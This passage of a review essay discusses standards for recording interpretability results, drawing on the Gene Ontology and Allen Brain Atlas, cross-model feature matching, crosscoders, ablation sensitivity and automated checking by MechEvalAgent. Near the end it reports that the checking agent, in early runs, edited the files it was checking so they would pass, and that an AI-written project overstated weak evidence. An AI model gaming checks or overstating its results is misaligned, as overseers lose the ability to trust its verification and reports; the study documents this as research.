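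Models may also use concepts that people have no name for. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread much of the classic evidence for neurons with arbitrary mixtures of functions. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, make the related point that responses that look unrelated may share a regularity that becomes clear only from the computations they support. A curator with a fixed list of labels would have to record "cat" and "car", which would suggest two functions where there might be one.

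Estimates of how many jobs a neuron has depend heavily on how a job is defined. Liu and colleagues found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in their model had a single role or one far more important than the rest. The two studies used different models, and they also counted differently. Liu and colleagues group descriptions of the text that activates a neuron, while Tigges and colleagues group the circuits it takes part in. A vocabulary could still cover neurons with several jobs, just as a gene can have many Gene Ontology terms, but it would have to specify what counts as one job.

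The case for a large compulsory vocabulary is weak for now. Researchers still disagree about what its terms should describe, and the history of the Gene Ontology (GO) suggests that correcting the terms later would make old and new results harder to compare.

### Free text with a few typed fields

A compromise would keep the free-text phrase and add fields for the distinctions it tends to lose. *ScopeSAE* (2026) already does a little of this by prompting GPT-4o for each feature's description, trigger type and score. It also compared GPT-4o's answers with those of human annotators.

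A fuller record for the "John" neuron might look like this. The field names, the trigger type and the wording of the descriptions are invented:

```json
{
  "unit": {"layer": 28, "neuron": 2760},
  "roles": [
    {
      "active_on": "facts whose answer is the name John",
      "trigger_type": "fact",
      "sign": "negative",
      "adds": "the name John",
      "terms": []
    }
  ],
  "sides_examined": ["input", "output"]
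}
```

`active_on` describes the input, `adds` describes the output, and `sign` shows which direction of activation has the effect. `roles` is a list, so a researcher who found a second role could add it without rewriting the first. `terms` could link to a vocabulary, or be an empty list for concepts with no agreed name.

The `sides_examined` field addresses the problem that caused so much trouble in GO. If `adds` were empty, this field would show whether researchers had looked for an effect on the output and found none, or had never looked. Nearly all existing labels would list only "input" here.

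The explainer could fill in most of these fields when it writes the label, so they would add little work. But different teams might fill them in differently. Two teams could test this by labelling the same few hundred features, first with free text and then with the typed fields and a short list of terms, and comparing how often they agreed under each method. Chouman and colleagues' experiments cannot show whether teams would agree, because one team's software produced all the records.

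## A shared map: the Allen Brain Atlas, and matching parts of different models

Typed fields could help two teams describe their features in the same way, but similar descriptions don't prove that a feature in one model corresponds to a feature in another. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they compare animals' brains. The Allen Institute gave them a shared map of the mouse brain, and laboratories can often place their measurements on it to within about a tenth of a millimetre. The map works because all mouse brains have much the same layout. Separately trained language models don't share a layout, so interpretability researchers have to match components by function.

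### A map of gene activity

Nearly every cell in a mouse has the same genes, but each cell uses only some of them. The institute's first project, which began in 2003, recorded where in the brain each gene is active. The team cut mouse brains into slices 25 micrometres thick and added a probe that sticks only to the product of one gene and leaves a visible stain. Automated microscopes photographed the slices. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2007) reported that the institute processed 16,000 slices a week and produced about 85 million images, totalling more than 600 TB.

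The Allen Institute announced in September 2006 that it had finished the atlas, with data on more than 21,000 genes. About 80% of genes turned out to be active in the brain, compared with earlier estimates of 60–70%. About 250 scientists were already using the atlas each working day. Paul Allen had provided $100 million to launch the institute and the project. According to Time, he contributed $41 million to the atlas itself.

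Comparing thousands of stained brains by eye would be hopeless. Lau, Ng and colleagues (2008), in *Exploration and visualization of gene expression with neuroanatomy*, explain how the institute automated it. They divided a reference brain into small cubes, and software found the part of each photograph that corresponded to each cube $C$. It then calculated the gene's "expression energy" there:

$$E(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{p \in C} M(p)\,I(p)$$

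Here $|C|$ is the number of pixels in the cube, $M(p)$ is 1 if pixel $p$ shows gene activity and 0 otherwise, and $I(p)$ is the pixel's intensity. Each gene became a list of numbers in the same order, so software could calculate the correlation between any two genes. A biologist could choose one gene and retrieve the 500 genes with the most similar patterns without naming a brain region.

The search was useful where the anatomical names were inadequate. The gene *Cd44* marks out a part of the hippocampus that anatomists had not previously distinguished, and a search starting from *Cd44* found other genes with a similar pattern.

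### An average brain with named regions

The first reference brain came from a single mouse, so any peculiarity of that animal became part of the map. *The Allen Mouse Brain Common Coordinate Framework* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) describes the third version, CCFv3, which averages the brains of 1,675 young adult mice.

The team started with an earlier template and reshaped each brain's image to fit it. They averaged the reshaped images, but the result still had the old template's shape. To correct this, they calculated the average change of shape across all the brains and applied its inverse to the averaged image. They then used the new image as the template and repeated the process until the shape settled.

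The software lined up the brains first, so averaging the images revealed detail instead of blurring it. In one part of the cortex, separate patches of cells process signals from individual whiskers, and these patches are much clearer in the average than in any one brain.

The template has about 506 million voxels, cubes 10 µm across. Anatomists and illustrators assigned each one to a brain structure, using stains, gene activity and nerve connections to decide where the borders were. According to the Allen Institute's *A new high resolution 3D map of the whole mouse brain*, the data-gathering and drawing took three years.

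The Allen Brain Atlas arranges its region names in a tree. The tree first divides the brain into grey matter, fibre tracts and fluid-filled spaces. Grey matter then divides into the cerebrum, brain stem and cerebellum, and so on down to structures such as a single layer of one visual area. Researchers can therefore add up measurements for a small region or for any larger region that contains it.

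Researchers can also ignore the atlas's regions and use only its coordinates. If the Allen Institute moves a border between regions, nearby voxels get new labels, but everyone's data keeps the same coordinates. Interpretability researchers could similarly keep a feature's identifier and measured activations fixed while revising its description.

### Placing a new brain on the map

Registration is the step that finds where each point in a new brain belongs on the template. For a point $x$ in the new image, the software calculates a point $y$ on the template:

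$$y = Mx + t + u(x)$$

$M$ rotates, stretches or skews the whole image, $t$ shifts it, and $u(x)$ makes a small local correction at each point. The software searches for the values that make the reshaped image most similar to the template. It can then look up the region at $y$, or run the calculation backwards to draw the template's borders on the original image. Wang and colleagues advise measuring distances and volumes on the original because registration changes them.

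Registration software is very consistent. In *Accurate determination of marker location within whole-brain microscopy images*, researchers ran the program brainreg 100 times on each of three brains and got identical results for each brain. To test accuracy, three experts used it to trace the paths of recording probes in seven other brains. The traces were a median of 57 µm from a landmark in the visual cortex, and the furthest was 142 µm away. In *Synchrotron Radiation‐Based Tomography of an Entire Mouse Brain with Sub‐Micron Voxels*, the average error across 70 pairs of landmarks was 80 µm. The mouse cortex is about a millimetre thick and has six layers, so errors like these could put a cell in the wrong layer.

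Some regions are also harder to align than others. *Detecting the effect of genetic diversity on brain composition* reports an accuracy score of 99.7% for the isocortex, the main layered part of the cortex, but 78.7% for the fluid-filled ventricles.

Errors have several causes. Cutting and staining can tear or distort a slice. The template comes from a type of microscopy that most laboratories don't use, so the software has to match images in which the same tissue looks different. The template is also larger than the brains used to make it, at 506 mm³ compared with an average of 435 mm³, because the team kept the dimensions of the older reference brain. Brains also vary from mouse to mouse. *Accurate Localization of Linear Probe Electrode Arrays across Multiple Brains* estimates that a 15% distortion could misplace electrodes by up to 0.15 mm over a span of 1 mm.

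Human judgement is an imperfect standard for checking the software. *aMAP is a validated pipeline for registration and segmentation* reports that when people outlined brain regions by hand, one person's repeated attempts differed at least as much as different people's attempts. The automated method was as accurate as the people and varied less. Some of the measured error therefore reflects uncertainty about where the borders are.

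### What other laboratories did with the data

The Allen Brain Observatory, a later project, recorded the activity of neurons in mice looking at images and films. It covered more than 63,000 neurons with microscopes and more than 40,000 with electrodes. By the end of 2022, 104 papers and preprints had reused the data, with first authors from 50 institutions, according to de Vries, Siegle and Koch in *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*.

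Some of the reuse depended on knowing where the electrodes were. The survey was about vision, but its probes also passed through the hippocampus, which is important for memory. At least three papers used those recordings, including one that found hippocampal cells that responded much more strongly to particular moments in a film than to others. If the files had listed only the visual areas the survey was designed to study, other researchers could easily have missed this data.

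CRCNS, an older repository, does not enforce a format. De Vries and colleagues found that the publications it lists had reused only 28 of its 150 datasets. The map and the file format don't fully explain the difference in reuse, because the Observatory's staff also wrote extensive documentation and software and taught people to use the data. They say that most academic laboratories could not assemble a team large enough to produce a similar resource.

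The project had problems too. When the institute updated its electrode recordings to the current NWB format, older versions of its own software could no longer read them. The data releases also had no DOIs of their own, which the authors regret. Researchers often cite only the paper that first described a dataset, so it is hard to tell who used the data and who only mentioned it.

CCFv3 has become the usual reference for mouse data. A large US survey of brain cell types and the European research platform EBRAINS both use it, according to *A guide to the BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network data ecosystem*.

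The DANDI Archive viewer also uses the Allen atlas. Each night, its software matches the region names in the archive's mouse datasets to the Allen list. In early 2026, it could place 48 datasets on the map, across 353 structures. The announcement does not give the total number of mouse datasets, so the share that the software could place is unknown. The 48 are about a tenth of the archive's NWB datasets, but the rest include other species. Software like this cannot place a recording if nobody wrote down its location or if the region name can't be matched to the list.

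### Confusion over versions and names

The three versions of the coordinate framework differ in more than detail. Wang and colleagues give these figures:

| Version | Reference brain | Voxel size | Labelled structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFv1 | One mouse | 200 µm | About 200, in one hemisphere |
| CCFv2 | One mouse | 100 µm | 860 |
| CCFv3 | Average of 1,675 mice | 10 µm | 658 |

CCFv3 has far smaller voxels than CCFv2 but fewer structures, largely because drawing each one in three dimensions took so long. Piluso, Verasztó and colleagues (2025), in *An extended and improved CCFv3 annotation and Nissl atlas*, found that only 527 of the finest grey-matter regions were directly comparable between the two versions. For the others, they had to use a larger region, higher in the tree, that both versions contained.

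CCFv3 also cuts off the front of the olfactory bulb, which processes smells, and the back of the cerebellum and medulla. Some researchers have had to discard data from outside these limits. Piluso and colleagues filled the gaps and added the spinal cord, which was useful but gave researchers another version to choose from.

Even the name "CCFv3" can refer to different sets of labels. The 2022 labels divide the hippocampus and olfactory bulb more finely than the 2017 labels, according to *DeMBA*, which describes an atlas of the developing mouse brain. The cell census guide describes CCFv3 as having 207 newly drawn structures with hundreds more to come, although Wang and colleagues had already published 658.

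Names cause similar trouble. The main visual area is "VISp" in the Allen atlas and "V1" in the main alternative. Kleven, Reiten and colleagues (2023) point out in *A neuroscientist's guide to using murine brain atlases* that researchers often use a familiar name instead of the one in the atlas they cite. Someone might write "striatum" for the region that most atlases call the "caudoputamen", and a reader might think the word includes a neighbouring region as well. Kleven and colleagues recommend using the atlas's own terms and citing its exact version. They also warn that registration software has its own version numbers, so a paper should give the software version too.

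### Why separately trained models have no common layout

Registration works because every mouse develops according to roughly the same plan, so the olfactory bulb, for example, is always at the front. The mice used to make the template were also of similar age and from one laboratory strain, and most of their brains were within about 11% of the average volume.

A neural network has no such constraint on the order of its neurons. If $W_{\text{in}}$ and $b$ are an MLP's input weights and biases, $W_{\text{out}}$ is its output weights and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function that it applies to each neuron, then

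$$W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x+b) = (W_{\text{out}}P^{\mathsf T})\,\phi(PW_{\text{in}}x+Pb)$$

for any $P$ that shuffles the neurons. The right-hand side lists the neurons in a new order and rearranges the output weights to match, so the answer is the same. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 MLP neurons, and the number of ways to order them has more than 9,000 digits. Training starts from random weights, which means chance decides which neuron ends up with which job. "Neuron 300" in one training run has no special connection to neuron 300 in another.

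Reordering neurons removes much of the difference between some networks. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) trained image classifiers separately, reordered the neurons of one to match another, and then averaged their weights with essentially no loss of performance. Wang and colleagues similarly aligned brains before averaging them. The reordering worked for fairly small classifiers with the same architecture. It requires a one-to-one match between neurons, which is impossible for language models with different numbers of layers or neurons.

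Locating cells on the Allen map is also easier than matching neurons or features. A researcher can use the map to show that cells from two mice are in the same region, but not that one cell is the counterpart of the other. The closest equivalent in a language model might be that two features are both in the middle layers, which is true of too many features to be much help.

### Matching by activations

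Researchers can instead match components by what activates them. They run the same text through both models and correlate the activations of every component in one with those of every component in the other. The Allen search for similar genes works the same way, but uses cubes of brain instead of pieces of text.

In an invented example, model A has two features and model B has three. Their activations on six words are:

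| Word | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Austin | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Paris | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Rome | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ranch | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| seven | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlations are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A2 | 1.00 | −0.32 | −0.32 |

A2 and B1 match perfectly, even though they have different numbers and B1 activates half as strongly. A1 responds to cities, which model B splits between two features, B2 and B3, one for Texan cities and the other for European ones. The sum of B2 and B3 has a correlation of 1 with A1. But a researcher who required a correlation of at least 0.7 between individual features would find no match for A1 and conclude that the models share only half of A's features.

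Piluso and colleagues dealt with a similar mismatch by going up the tree of brain regions. Feature dictionaries have no agreed tree, so a record of the match would have to state the relationship itself. It might look like this, with invented field names and full identifiers in place of the short ones:

```json
{
  "from": ["A1"],
  "to": ["B2", "B3"],
  "relation": "one_to_many",
  "measure": "correlation of activations",
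  "separate_scores": [0.50, 0.50],
  "combined_score": 1.00,
  "text": "six-word example"
}
```

The `text` field is essential because the result depends on the words tested. Without "Paris" and "Rome", A1 and B2 would have a correlation of 1 and look like the same feature.

Correlating rare features takes a lot of text. A feature that is active on 0.004% of tokens, like the Llama feature on Neuronpedia, would fire about once in 25,000 tokens. If two features each fired only once, their correlation would be 1 when they fired on the same token and about 0 otherwise. Getting even 100 activations would take about 2.5 million tokens. If the models have different tokenizers, someone also has to decide how to compare a word that is one token in one model and three in the other.

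Correlation works for any kind of unit, so a researcher could use it to compare the "Texas" features in Gemma-2-2B with the neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. But it only compares what activates the components, so a convincing match would also require intervening on both to see whether this changes the models' answers in the same way.

### How much recurs between training runs

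*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to GPT-2 models trained from five random starts. It compared neurons over 100 million tokens and found that only 1–5% had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs. Those neurons usually had clear interpretations. The models may still have learned the same things, since a function that one neuron performs in one model could be spread over several neurons in another.

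Even two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features, though SAE features were supposed to be better units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. Both SAEs described the same activations, so the researchers could compare the features' directions without matching how the features activated on text. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds.

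Paulo and Belrose found the same problem in several layers of three language models. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active for each token, were less stable than an older design that penalises the total activation. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down a model's activations but should not be taken as a complete list of the features the model uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, they report an average similarity of 0.80 between the matched features of TopK SAEs trained on language model activations, and argue that researchers should treat consistency as a goal. This average isn't directly comparable with the 30%, which is a share of matched features. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair scored 0.80, or that 60% of pairs scored 1 and the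 rest 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.7, the share of matched features would be 100% in the first case and 60% in the second.

Neuroscientists have had a similar disagreement over spike sorting, the step that assigns electrical pulses to individual cells. De Vries and colleagues describe a study in which researchers ran six sorting programs on one of the Observatory's recordings. More than 1,000 supposed cells appeared in only one program's results, while just 73 appeared in at least five. The researchers then ran the programs on simulated recordings, where they knew which cells were real. Most of the cells that only one program found were false, and the programs agreed well on the real ones.

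Discarding every feature that appears in only one SAE could remove real features. A language model may have more features than a dictionary has room for, in which case two training runs could each recover a different selection of real ones. Researchers could investigate this with artificial activations built from known features, though these may be much simpler than real activations. Until they know more, a feature's record should probably state how many other training runs it appeared in. Raw neurons avoid this particular problem because they don't depend on a dictionary.

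### Crosscoders and shared dictionaries

Another approach is to train one dictionary on both models, which removes the need to match features afterwards. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for this in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder reads the activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ that two models produce for the same text, and describes both with a single set of features $f$:

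$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^A x^A + W_{\text{enc}}^B x^B + b)$$

$$\hat{x}^A = W_{\text{dec}}^A f + b^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W_{\text{dec}}^B f + b^B$$

ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Each feature $i$ has one direction in each model, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, and their relative lengths show how much each model uses the feature:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

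A value near 0.5 suggests that the models share the feature. A value near 0 suggests that the feature belongs only to A, and a value near 1 suggests that it belongs only to B. For example, if the lengths are 0.1 in A and 1.9 in B, $\rho_i$ is 0.95.

These values can be misleading. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard method for training crosscoders penalises the length of each direction, so it can shrink a feature's direction to zero in one model even when that model represents the concept. It can also split a shared concept into separate features for each model. Many features that appeared to be new in the chat version were products of this method. Training with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead, reduced the problem. The remaining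 chat features included several related to refusing requests.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) extends the shared dictionary to several image models at once. The features the dictionary finds in one model must reconstruct the activations of all the others. This favours concepts the models have in common, so the method could miss something important that only one of them has learned.

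A shared dictionary is convenient for a data standard because "feature 253" refers to the same entry in every model the dictionary covers. However, adding a model requires more training, and the new dictionary may number its features differently. The random seed could also affect which features appear, as it does with ordinary SAEs.

### What could serve as a common reference

A fixed set of texts would be the simplest reference. Every laboratory would run the same passages through its model and publish the activations of its features or neurons. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, show how fixed inputs can even provide coordinates. They describe an activation $x$ by its similarity to the same model's activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for $n$ chosen inputs:

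$$r(x) = \big(\cos(x,a_1),\,\dots,\,\cos(x,a_n)\big)$$

Here $\cos$ measures how closely two directions agree. Rotating all of a model's activations together changes the raw numbers but not these similarities. Using the similarities as coordinates, Moschella and colleagues could join the first part of one network to the last part of another without further training.

A text set is a poor test of features for anything it leaves out. A collection of English web pages, for example, would not work well for Korean grammar or faults in computer code. The set would also need updating as models acquired new abilities, and each edition would need its own version number, as the Allen labels do. If the texts were published, later models might train on them and respond to them as memorised passages.

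The second possibility is a reference model, which would serve the same purpose as the template brain. Laboratories would match their models to one open model with a fixed feature dictionary. Connecting 50 models, including the reference, would take 49 sets of matches instead of the 1,225 needed to compare every pair.

But matches through a third model can be weak. If a feature in A has a correlation of 0.8 with one in the reference model, and that feature has a correlation of 0.8 with one in B, the correlation between A and B could be as low as

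$$0.8 \times 0.8 - \sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.8^2)} = 0.28$$

A small reference model would also lack features that larger models have. Those features would have no place on the map, just as the front of the olfactory bulb is missing from CCFv3, and they might be the ones researchers most want to study in a new model.

Models fine-tuned from the same base model are the closest equivalent to a strain of laboratory mice. They all start from the same weights, so neuron 300 begins as the same neuron in each. If a team adapts the base model's dictionary instead of training a new one, the feature numbers carry over too. Matching numbers are only a first guess that two components correspond, because fine-tuning can change what a component does. Researchers can check each guess by comparing activations and repeating interventions.

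Shared numbering works only within a family of models. If a developer trains its next model from scratch, the numbering no longer matches, even if the new model has the same name and architecture. Removing neurons or merging two models can also break the match. A sensible first standard might therefore use shared numbering within a family and a fixed set of texts between families. The texts would also work for closed models, since a company could publish how its features respond to each passage without releasing the weights.

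## Recording evidence and how a result was obtained

Two teams studied the same kind of network on the same task and disagreed about how it works, even though the networks were small enough for researchers to test every possible input. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) gave one explanation, and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gave another. Both papers passed peer review. A third team later found that each explanation was partly right.

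### Two explanations of one network

The networks learned to combine reorderings of a few items. With five cards, for example, there are 120 possible shuffles. The network receives two and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both. Mathematicians call such a set of shuffles a group, and combining two of them a group operation.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a grid of numbers. It looks up the matrices for the two inputs $x$ and $y$, multiplies them in its one hidden layer, and gives each possible answer $z$ the score

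$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(x)\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z)^{-1}\big)$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the matrix for $x$ and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest for the correct answer because the matrices then cancel out. In the network that the team studied most closely, scores calculated this way explained 84.8% of the variance in the real ones. When the researchers removed the main part of the product from the hidden layer, the network did worse than random guessing.

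Stander and colleagues copied the setup and found neurons that seemed to follow individual cards. For example, a neuron might test whether the card in place 1 ends up in place 5. The first shuffle moves that card to place $p$, and the second moves the card in place $q$ to place 5, so the card goes from 1 to 5 only if $p = q$. The neuron gets a number for $p$ from one shuffle and the negative of the number for $q$ from the other, using a code such as 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 for the five places. If the sum isn't zero, the card did not go from 1 to 5. The network can identify the combined shuffle by using such tests for all 25 pairs of places.

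This explanation led to the odd prediction that the network should improve if the hidden layer made negative sums positive instead of setting them to zero, which loses information. The researchers made this change, and the error fell. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. In the most common case for five cards, there is one vector for each card, and each neuron handles a pair of vectors. The neurons' values therefore come from the matrices, as the first team observed, but depend only on where particular cards go, as the second team observed. The new explanation also shows why networks preferred one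 set of 4 × 4 matrices to another of the same size, which the first paper had left unexplained. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the preferred set and 100 for the other.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks they trained, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. The program based on following cards guaranteed 0% for every network. The second team could still be right, because that program may have made overly pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks.

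### Which details would have exposed the difference

The disagreement in this case came from the analysis. Stander and colleagues describe their setup as identical to the earlier one, so a record of the architecture, training data and settings would have shown no difference. Lan and colleagues, who use the case to argue for better auditing, instead attribute the disagreement to inconsistent experimental methods.

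It would have helped most to record observations, such as "each neuron's values come from one set of matrices", separately from interpretations, such as "the network multiplies matrices". Both teams' observations about individual neurons held in every network that Wu and colleagues examined, and only the interpretations conflicted.

In a record of Chughtai and colleagues' result, a field for what remains unexplained would list the hidden layer. They could recover the product matrix from that layer almost exactly, but did not fully explain how its neurons did the multiplication. In the main group of neurons, the product accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, and the two input matrices accounted for most of the rest.

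The record should also have included a control, the same test run on a network where the explanation is false. Wu and colleagues repeated the second team's interventions on a network that could not work by following cards, and the results went in the same direction. The second team's results were therefore weak evidence for the explanation, although the interventions could have ruled it out.

### How the choice of test changes the result

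Language models are harder to test because researchers can't try every input, so they have to choose prompts, a measure of success and a way to interfere with the model. In activation patching, they copy the activation of a component $k$ from a run on the original prompt into a run on an altered prompt $x'$. The component's score, $\Delta(k) = F(M_k(x')) - F(M(x'))$, is the resulting change in $F$, a measure of the output. Changing $x'$ or $F$ can change which component looks important, as can changing the replacement value in an ablation.

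The following numbers are invented. They concern attention heads that help a model answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

| Choice | Component | Effect with the first option | Effect with the second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered prompt: "Oakland" for "Dallas", or "governor" for "capital" | Head that carries "Texas" | 2 | 0 |
| | Head that carries "capital" | 0 | 3 |
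| Metric: difference between two scores, or probability of "Austin" | Head that carries "Texas" | 2 | 7 percentage points |
| | Head that favours the word "located" | 0 | 20 percentage points |
| Ablation: replace with zero, or with the average | Head that carries "Texas" | 3 | 2 |
| | Head that always favours place names | 5 | 0 |

The altered prompt matters because patching can only detect information that differs between the two prompts. Dallas and Oakland are in different states, but both prompts ask for a capital, so restoring the "capital" head has no effect.

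For the metric, suppose the model has only three possible answers to the Oakland prompt: "Austin" with a score of 1, "Sacramento" with 2 and "located" with 4. Probabilities are proportional to $e$ raised to the score, so "Austin" has a probability of about 4%. Patching the "Texas" head changes the first two scores to 2 and 1, so "Austin" overtakes "Sacramento" and its probability rises to 11%. Patching the other head instead lowers the score of "located" to 0 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The probability of "Austin" then rises to 24%, although "Sacramento" is still more likely.

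Lan and colleagues illustrate this mistake with an imaginary medical audit. In it, a paper claims to have found the components a model uses to recognise heart attacks, but it measures only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead compare the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several components have almost no effect or a negative one.

The head that favours place names adds 5 to the score for "Austin" on every prompt. Replacing its output with zero removes all 5, but replacing it with its average output changes nothing, because the average is also 5. Zero is better for finding everything the model needs to produce the answer, including what makes it name a place at all, while the average is better for finding what makes it name Austin rather than another place.

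### One circuit, many scores

Real circuits are just as sensitive to these choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices that define an ablation:

- the level of detail, such as heads or neurons
- whether to interfere with whole components, single connections or complete paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
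- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to an altered one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier papers and found seven different combinations.

They then retested the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, the one for indirect object identification. They measured a simple version of faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the right name that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. The team that discovered the circuit had reported 87%, but other reasonable methods gave scores below 0% or above 100%.

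| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of an average | Lower, but not significantly so for connections |
| Ablate at every token position instead of selected ones | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the average | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of the scores | Much higher |

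The last change, the order of adding and dividing, can greatly alter the result. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 0.1 points above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 0.5. Adding up the margins first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. A record that lists only "faithfulness" doesn't show which method was used.

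The method that uses connections at selected token positions best matches the original team's description of the circuit, but its median score was well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a good average could hide many prompts on which the circuit behaved nothing like the model.

The choice of ablation method can even change which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had built from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input has no effect, but replacing it with zero destroys information that the program needs. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Three circuit discovery algorithms had appeared to make mistakes on this model and a similar one. When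 Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the algorithms and the reference circuit, all three found the circuit perfectly.

Seth and colleagues, citing Miller and colleagues, say that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-discovery methods. The experiments with the tiny transformers support a slightly different point, that apparent failures can disappear when the ablations match. Either way, a ranking means little unless readers know which ablation produced it. In response, Seth and colleagues gave their toolkit six tests of a circuit, so that users don't have to rely on one score.

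### Reviewing claims after publication

Many useful checks never appear in a paper. Lan and colleagues give the example of a forum comment by someone who had retested the indirect object circuit with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. A researcher who read only the original paper would not know this, and posts on social media or chat servers can disappear.

One proposal is a public platform for "continuous review", where researchers could add criticisms, failed experiments, partial results and replications at any time, next to the code and claims they concern. Researchers would get credit on their profiles for small contributions, which currently do little for their careers. The community would also debate guidelines there, such as which control a claim about a circuit needs, and could revise them as evidence accumulated.

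The most relevant part for a data standard is a system that would link each claim to the specific experiments, plots and assumptions it depends on, rather than to whole papers. For example, the claim that a model uses a "Texas" step might depend on an intervention, which depends on the label of a feature. If someone showed that the label was wrong, the system would warn everyone following the claim. Lan and colleagues suggest that software could also estimate how certain each claim is, but they would leave the final judgement to people.

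Two researchers could accept the same experiment but disagree about whether a claim depends on it, so the proposal lets them keep separate versions of the graph. This is realistic, but it means there would not always be one shared audit trail. The platform also has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would need many to be useful.

One small tool asks a language model whether a written explanation of a circuit includes ten kinds of evidence. A sample explanation passed eight checks. It failed the other two because it omitted results from several random starts and what happened when components tied for removal. The tool checks only the written explanation, so one that describes a control its authors never ran could still pass.

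### Judging papers by running their code

Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, the AI agent that reran 30 interpretability projects, to see whether software could check the experiments themselves. AI wrote 20 of the projects, half of which repeated known studies and half of which investigated open questions. The other ten were repositories from published human research.

The system used a three-part checklist. The first part covered whether the plan, code, results and conclusions agreed with one another. For the second part, an agent ran the code and tried to reproduce the results from the plan and instructions. It could not see the original report, so it could not copy the answers. A separate agent then compared the two sets of results, allowing a difference of up to 5%. The third part covered whether the finding also applied to new examples or another model.

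Human experts used the same checklist and took an average of 2.2 hours per project, and 3.35 hours for the human-written ones. MechEvalAgent typically took less than half an hour for the AI-written projects and about an hour for the others. Its verdicts matched the experts' more than 80% of the time. Versions that could read the material but not run the code agreed with the experts about 45% of the time, on average.

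The experts identified 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent found 67 of them. It also reported 51 that the experts had missed, including the correlation that changed on a rerun because the original run had covered only some of the examples. When both noticed a problem, the agent's explanation tended to be more specific. In one AI-written project, the report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's original performance. MechEvalAgent cited the figure, while the human expert wrote only that the justification was insufficient. One human-written repository lacked code for two of its paper's experiments. MechEvalAgent named both, while the expert noted only that parts of the results were not implemented.

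Missing statistics were the most common inconsistency. All 20 AI-written projects and four of the ten human-written ones lacked suitable error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for their main results.

Not all of the 51 extra failures are clear errors. The agent often objected to repeated code that the experts considered acceptable, and the agent and experts agreed on that item in fewer than half of the projects. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project was examined by only one of them. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the files it was supposed to check so that they would pass. The team then restricted its access to those files.

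Still, the study shows that much of the checking could be automatic if researchers published their plans, code and results in a predictable form. The team had to reorganise every project before the system could check it, and for the human-written projects they also had to extract the goals and methods from the papers. Most of this preparation would be unnecessary if researchers used a standard record from the start.

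### What happened in genomics

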